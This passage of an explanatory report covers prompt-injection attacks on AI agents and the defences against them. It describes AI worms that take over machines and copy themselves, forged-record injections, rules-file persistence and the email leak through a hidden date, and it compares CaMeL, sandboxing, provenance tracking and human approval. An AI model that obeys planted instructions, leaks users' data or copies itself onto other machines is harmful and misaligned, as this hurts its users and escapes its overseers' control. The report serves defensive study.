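The improvement was large all the same. Attacks that imitate the model's reasoning had succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. But a low rate per attempt gives limited protection against somebody who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

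At a 4% success rate, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 17 attempts, while at 0.05% that takes nearly 1,400. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real ones aren't. Few attackers are as good as GPT-Red, which could practise on the model before each attempt. The contest test also left out a product's other safeguards.

### A worm that runs on stolen computers

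A language model can also supply the skill needed to break into computers. Worms that use a model this way could spread without the attacker paying for expertise or computing at each new victim, though they are not self-replicating prompts.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026), a study led from the University of Toronto, describes a test on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines. The team gave each machine weaknesses common in company networks. The worm used an open-weight model that could run on one graphics processor. When the worm took over a machine with a suitable processor, it installed a copy of the model there, and copies of the worm on weaker devices sent their queries to that machine.

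In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm took control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4 of them. The longest chain had seven generations. The paper reports that the worm took over 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 machines is 70%. The worm found 31.3 weaknesses on average, and the 73.8% figure matches the share of those that it exploited.

The worm also used public advisories to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training had ended. Victims can stop an older worm by repairing a known list of flaws, because it carries a fixed set of methods, but this worm could try other methods.

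Stolen computing makes each further infection almost free to the attacker. If building the worm costs *F* and each infection costs *c*, the average cost over *n* infections is

*F*/*n* + *c*.

A hypothetical worm that costs $100,000 to build and nothing to spread would cost $5,000 per machine if it infected 20 machines and $10 per machine if it infected 10,000. Most of the skill therefore goes into building the first copy. Guan and colleagues needed considerable skill because small models lose track of long tasks and lack specialised knowledge. They built software that divided the work into stages, kept notes and gave the model technical information when the task required it. They withheld the details, so a criminal would have to repeat that work.

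Choosing a model is the easy part of building an AI worm. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* reports that the team used a model anyone can download, but doesn't name it. The team's blog, CleverHans, stresses that the worm doesn't depend on any commercial AI platform, so no provider could cut it off.

A test a month earlier by the research group Palisade also suggests that larger models aren't always better at copying themselves. According to Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026), a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters made working copies of itself in 33% of attempts, while one with 122 billion did so in 19%. In one run, the smaller model spread across four computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single prompt.

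### Anthropic's television boxes

Both of those worms need victim machines with powerful processors. In October 2026, Anthropic published tests of whether an AI worm could run on cheap household devices instead. Tom's Hardware describes the tests in *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

The researchers first bought 15 Android boxes, which connect a television to the internet, for about $55 each. They split a 26-billion-parameter model across all 15, and it produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, a 100-token answer takes more than four minutes.

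A separate test measured spreading across eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 was far too large to run on the devices, so it ran on a server elsewhere and installed a much smaller model on each one. The devices also had no password protection, as Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* reports, so the test left out most of the work of breaking in.

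Anthropic therefore hasn't yet demonstrated a complete worm, because the models that could run on the machines needed help to spread, and the one that could spread unaided was too large to run on them. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models under 30 billion parameters could manage the separate steps but struggled to complete the sequence. Anthropic projected that models of that size could complete it by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. One evaluator quoted in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* would have guessed the summer of 2027.

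Even a successful worm would be slow. Anthropic estimated that setting up a nine-billion-parameter model on a new victim would take 28 to 51 hours at the boxes' speed, while an ordinary worm can infect a machine in seconds. Two million infected boxes would provide about as much computing as 40 high-end graphics processors. Tom's Hardware notes that moving the large model files between devices would create traffic that is very easy to detect. The estimates are rough because Anthropic based them on one type of device and one past network of hijacked machines.

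Michael Bailey, who has studied worms at Georgia Tech and elsewhere since the early 2000s, told Engadget that AI would mostly change who does the work. Criminals already run malware on many kinds of household devices, but a person has to adapt it to each new kind. Bailey thinks a model could do this instead, although he didn't find Anthropic's demonstration of the idea compelling.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) quotes Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois, who says that people who use AI to improve their own attacks are a more immediate threat than worms of this kind. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) documents cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which such attackers used Claude models, and concludes that AI lets them work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources.

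## Which defences limit the damage, and what do they cost?

Defenders can train a model to refuse planted instructions, or they can build the system so that a model that follows them can do little harm. Training barely restricts what users can do, but the model will still sometimes follow planted instructions, and nobody can predict which text will cause this. Limits enforced by ordinary software can completely prevent a particular harm, but they also block some of the work people want the agent to do.

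### Why a low failure rate isn't enough

Recent models resist ordinary injections well. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that an agent built on GPT-5.2 with no added defence followed only 0.2% of 935 planted instructions. But if an attacker emails an instruction to 1,000 employees, and each employee's assistant has an independent 0.2% chance of obeying it, the chance that at least one obeys is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. In practice, assistants that run the same model will tend to resist or obey the same text together, so the chance that at least one obeys is lower, but an instruction that works on one assistant may work on hundreds.

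Tests with a fixed list of attacks tend to overstate protection. According to Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of twelve defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Attack success against many of those defences had originally been reported as near zero.

Training a model to ignore instructions also doesn't help when the planted text contains none. Agents often receive tool results as records with separate fields, such as a comment's author and its text. In agent data injection, the attacker writes a comment that imitates the layout of a record, and the model mistakes part of it for a genuine entry by somebody else. Of 108 such attacks, 49.1% succeeded against the GPT-5.2 agent that had resisted nearly all planted instructions. A filter that caught 35% of the planted instructions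 caught none of the forged records.

Written warnings help only a little. Zhang and colleagues, who built AgentWorm, added security rules that OpenClaw users had published to the agents' own instruction files. The worm's success rate fell from 65% to 55% with general advice to be careful, and to 53% with a rule to treat outside content as data. An explicit ban on changing the rules file lowered it to 37%. The worm's lines could already be in the same file as the ban, and the models often followed whichever gave more specific steps.

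### Checking everyone who will read the answer

Access control normally checks whether the person asking may open a document. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that an assistant should check everyone involved in the conversation. They give this example:

1. Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting. The email contains a hidden instruction about a project's revenue, which Bob isn't supposed to know.
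2. Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply.
3. The assistant searches her documents and finds that the revenue is $7 million.
4. The draft proposes meeting on 7 May. Alice sees an ordinary date and sends it.

Alice may read the revenue figure, so a check of her permissions finds nothing wrong. Under the stricter rule, if *P* is the set of participants and ACL(*d*) is the set of people who may open document *d*, the model may read *d* only if

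*P* ⊆ ACL(*d*).

Bob has no access to the revenue figure, so the model never receives it and can't hide it in a date. Anyone copied on the email counts as a participant too. If the assistant only writes drafts, the system can ask Alice for explicit consent to use the document. If the assistant sends emails by itself, the system has to leave the document out.

The same rule applies to fine-tuning: a person may use a model only if they can open every document it was trained on. A company-wide model could then be trained only on documents that everyone can open, and only payroll staff could use a model trained on payroll files. Finding the largest combination of people and documents that satisfies the rule is computationally hard. Bhatt and colleagues therefore start from the company's existing access lists, and Microsoft offers a version of this in its Copilot Tuning product.

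The rule doesn't rely on the model's judgement, but it requires correct access lists. It also leaves the assistant very few documents it can use when an employee writes to outsiders, who are allowed to open almost none of the company's documents. It should hinder Morris II, because the assistant couldn't use the hotel's email to the travel desk in a draft to the accounts department, which has no access to that email. It probably wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, where the employee was the only participant and the data left through an image address.

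### Planning before reading

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates the model that plans from the model that reads outside text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes how it works. Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise the Lisbon hotel's brochure and email the summary to a colleague.

1. A planning model reads the employee's request, but not the brochure. It writes a short program that fetches the brochure, has it summarised and emails the result.
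2. Ordinary software runs the program and stores the brochure where the planning model can't see it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the brochure and writes the summary.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks where the data came from and whether the company's policies allow this use of it.

A hidden instruction to email the travel budget to the hotel could spoil the summary, but it couldn't add a step to the program.

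Peters-Gill and colleagues tested teams of agents on five models, with 949 attacks per model. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded when each agent used it. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accounted for most of the successful attacks without CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though the researchers warn that it might not resist attacks designed for that model.

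The attacks that still succeeded exploited the handover between agents. In a separate demonstration, where every agent used CaMeL, a coordinating agent fetched job applicants' details from a database containing a planted instruction, then asked a second agent to send a summary to a colleague. The coordinator did not follow the instruction but copied it into its request, and the second agent's planning model treated it as the user's words. The second agent then emailed the details to an outsider as well as the colleague. The researchers' improved version of CaMeL passes outside text separately from the request, and none of the attacks succeeded against it.

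Matsuoka reports that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a common benchmark for agents. Many failures happen because CaMeL makes its plan before it reads the data. If the brochure says that guests must book by phone, an ordinary agent can change its approach, but CaMeL can follow only the steps that its planner anticipated. *Learning to Inject* (2026) objects that such designs give up the flexibility that makes agents useful. The loss was smaller for the strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested.

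### Tracking where data came from

An attacker can still change the data used in a fixed plan, such as the account number in a payment the user requested. Software can label each piece of data with its origin and give the same label to anything computed from it. A policy can then forbid payments to an account number that came from an email.

The agent data injection study compared several defences on GPT-5.2:

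| Defence | Forged-record attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Unpredictable codes in field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which applies rules to each tool call | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking | 0% | 36.5% |

The codes make forged fields easier to spot, but they didn't help when the attacker added a false payment to a list that the agent only had to total. CaMeL's ordinary tracking let 23.1% of attacks through because a bug dropped the labels when the second model extracted a value. Strict tracking also covers indirect influence, such as when outside text determines which branch of the program runs. It was the only defence that stopped every attack, but with it the agent completed fewer than half of the tasks it could otherwise complete.

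Even a correct plan can leak data. Alice asked for a reply, and searching her documents is a reasonable step in writing one, so Bhatt and colleagues argue that CaMeL would let Bob's attack through. They also argue that an attacker can get around CaMeL's policies by disguising the data.

### Limiting what can leave

Blocking outbound channels helps when a model has already followed an attacker's instructions. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* describes a hostile forum post that enters a company's RAG index and makes the model put internal documents into a web address. The company can strip web addresses from answers and have the browser refuse to contact unapproved sites. It can also process forum posts and internal documents in separate model calls, so that the call containing the post has no confidential text to leak.

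These defences remove links from answers and prevent any single call from comparing an outside claim with an internal document. Limits on outbound data also miss data that leaves through an approved site, as in EchoLeak, or that never leaves the system, as in the ServiceNow case.

### A sandbox that nobody switched on

Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds of protection included in OpenClaw against AgentWorm. One limits which commands the agent can run. The other, a sandbox, runs the agent's tools in an isolated environment and discards any changes when the session ends.

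| Stage of the attack | No protection | Command limits | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm saved in the rules file | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Harmful task carried out | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Worm passed on | 76% | 70% | 0% |

Limits on the agents' commands stopped the harmful task but barely slowed the worm, because OpenClaw agents edit files through a separate tool. The sandbox stopped the attack completely, whichever model the agent used, because it kept the worm's lines out of the real rules file.

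The researchers then looked at OpenClaw configuration files published on GitHub. Of the 82 they could read, none had the sandbox switched on, and three limited which commands the agent could run. Fifty-one required a login to contact the agent, but AgentWorm arrives in conversations that have already passed that check. Only 14 of the files the researchers collected came from active deployments, so the survey can't be used to estimate how many of the 40,000 installations use a sandbox.

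Zhang and colleagues want the sandbox to be on by default. They didn't measure what users would lose, but an agent whose changes disappear can't keep notes or edit its owner's documents unless the owner gives it access to a permanent folder, where planted text could also persist. A sandbox also doesn't stop an agent from misusing a mailbox it is connected to. Willison (2026) therefore recommends also restricting network access and keeping login keys and personal folders away from coding agents.

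### Asking a person first

Human approval can stop an action that looks wrong, but Alice would have approved the reply proposing 7 May. Approval also takes time. One OpenClaw user reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving actions and went back to an older version. Another reported that permanently approving one harmless command had also approved the program that runs all commands.

Automatic checks can mislead the reviewer. In the agent data injection study, one check referred 14 of the 108 attacks to a person but gave the right reason for only one of them. Willison describes a case in which an automatic approval system let malware start on a computer, then blocked Claude's command to stop it.

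Approval probably works best when requests are rare and show exactly what will happen, such as the recipient and full text of an email. Models can also learn to request clarification before acting. In the experiments for *Learning to Inject*, Claude Haiku 4.5 did this so consistently that it disrupted the test, which was designed for agents that act immediately.

### Protecting what an agent remembers

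Simple permissions can't distinguish useful notes from planted ones. In one agent framework, Zha and Wang's worm persisted in the agent's files even after they switched off messaging. Switching off file writing instead stopped the worm from persisting, but it could still spread.

Their May 2026 study proposes a defence based on the sequence they had found in persistent infections, in which an agent saves hostile text, loads it again and then takes a risky action. The defence breaks the sequence at a different point for each kind of content:

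- *Standing rules.* The agent can't edit them. Only an administrator can, through a separate channel.
- *Working files.* If outside text may have influenced a file, the software won't load it into a model that can still take risky actions. Other programs may check the file if they return only a limited result, such as an error code.
- *Memory.* New notes go into a holding area that the model doesn't load automatically. The software accepts a note into trusted memory only if it has a fixed format, an allowed source, a limited scope, little authority and an expiry date.
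- *Emails and web pages.* The agent may read them, but then loses the power to send messages, run commands or change trusted memory until its context is cleared or an outside check restores that power.

Zha and Wang prove that no infection can complete the sequence under these rules. The proof assumes that the software controls every load and every risky action, that labels survive restarts, and that the model can't remove the labels. In tests on one framework, the defence blocked all the attacks they had demonstrated, and they report that ordinary work continued. They haven't yet published how much delay it adds.

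The proof also assumes that the software refuses risky actions after the agent reads outside text, but the design lets a person approve them. One mistaken approval could complete the sequence. An email assistant reads outside text all day, so it would either need constant approvals or spend much of its time unable to send anything. The memory rules also exclude many useful free-form notes.

### Cleaning up after an attack

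Deleting the hotel's email doesn't delete the notes and summaries an assistant made from it. Matsuoka recommends roughly this order of work:

1. Revoke the agents' credentials, block outbound traffic and stop agents from forwarding or synchronising anything.
2. Preserve the logs and list every place that could hold planted text, including memory, search indexes, summaries, startup files and add-ons.
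3. Rebuild memory and indexes from records of known origin. A backup of the whole database may contain the planted text.
4. Reinstall add-ons from verified copies and replace passwords and keys.
5. Keep other agents from copying the infection back, test the rebuilt system, and restore its powers gradually.

The third step requires a record of where each note came from. Without one, a company may have to discard everything saved since the earliest possible date of the attack. NVIDIA also recommends letting users see and delete what an assistant remembers about them. This would have given the traveller in Forcepoint's hypothetical example a chance to notice the false booking company.

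### What each defence leaves open

No study has tested all these defences against the same attacks, so parts of this table are inferences from how they work.

| Defence | What it can stop | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Most familiar planted instructions | New wording, repeated attempts, false facts |
| Checking every participant | Leaks to recipients who may not open a document | False answers, leaks through web addresses |
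| CaMeL's fixed plan | Extra actions requested by planted text | False data inside a planned action |
| Strict data tracking | Use of outside data where a policy forbids it | Anything the policies don't cover |
| Outbound limits | Leaks to unapproved servers | Leaks through approved sites or inside the company |
| Sandbox | Worms saved in the agent's own files | Misuse of connected mailboxes and other applications |
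| Human approval | Actions that look wrong | Disguised leaks, careless approvals |
| Zha and Wang's re-entry defence | Infections that return through files or memory | False answers, mistaken approvals |

A false hotel limit in a document that everyone is allowed to read gets past most of these defences, because the assistant only has to repeat it for the attack to work. Filters on retrieved text and checks on a document's source are more direct defences against this problem.

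### Can prompt injection be solved?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be, as Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, an older attack on databases, by keeping commands and data separate. The NCSC's post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, argues that current defences against prompt injection try to impose a similar separation on a technology that has none. It advises developers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper with special powers that an outsider can trick into misusing them. The Record quotes the post as calling injection a "residual risk" that developers have to manage through design and operation, which may mean not using models for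 some jobs.

AI laboratories have put more effort into making models resist attacks. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, which greatly reduced the number of successful attacks but did not eliminate them. Developers who build on these models still can't count on that resistance. NVIDIA's guiding principle is "Assume prompt injection," and it recommends training as one layer of defence.

Neither view assumes that a model will always refuse, and they differ mainly in how much to rely on training. That choice should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A 0.2% failure rate may be acceptable for an assistant that suggests restaurants, but not for one that can move a company's money.

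System design can already prevent some specific harms, whatever the model does, but it is unclear how much less useful this has to make the system. Peters-Gill and colleagues' results suggest that better planning models may reduce the loss, but some of it comes from the task itself. If an employee asks an assistant to carry out the requests in this morning's emails, the assistant can't plan the work without reading them.
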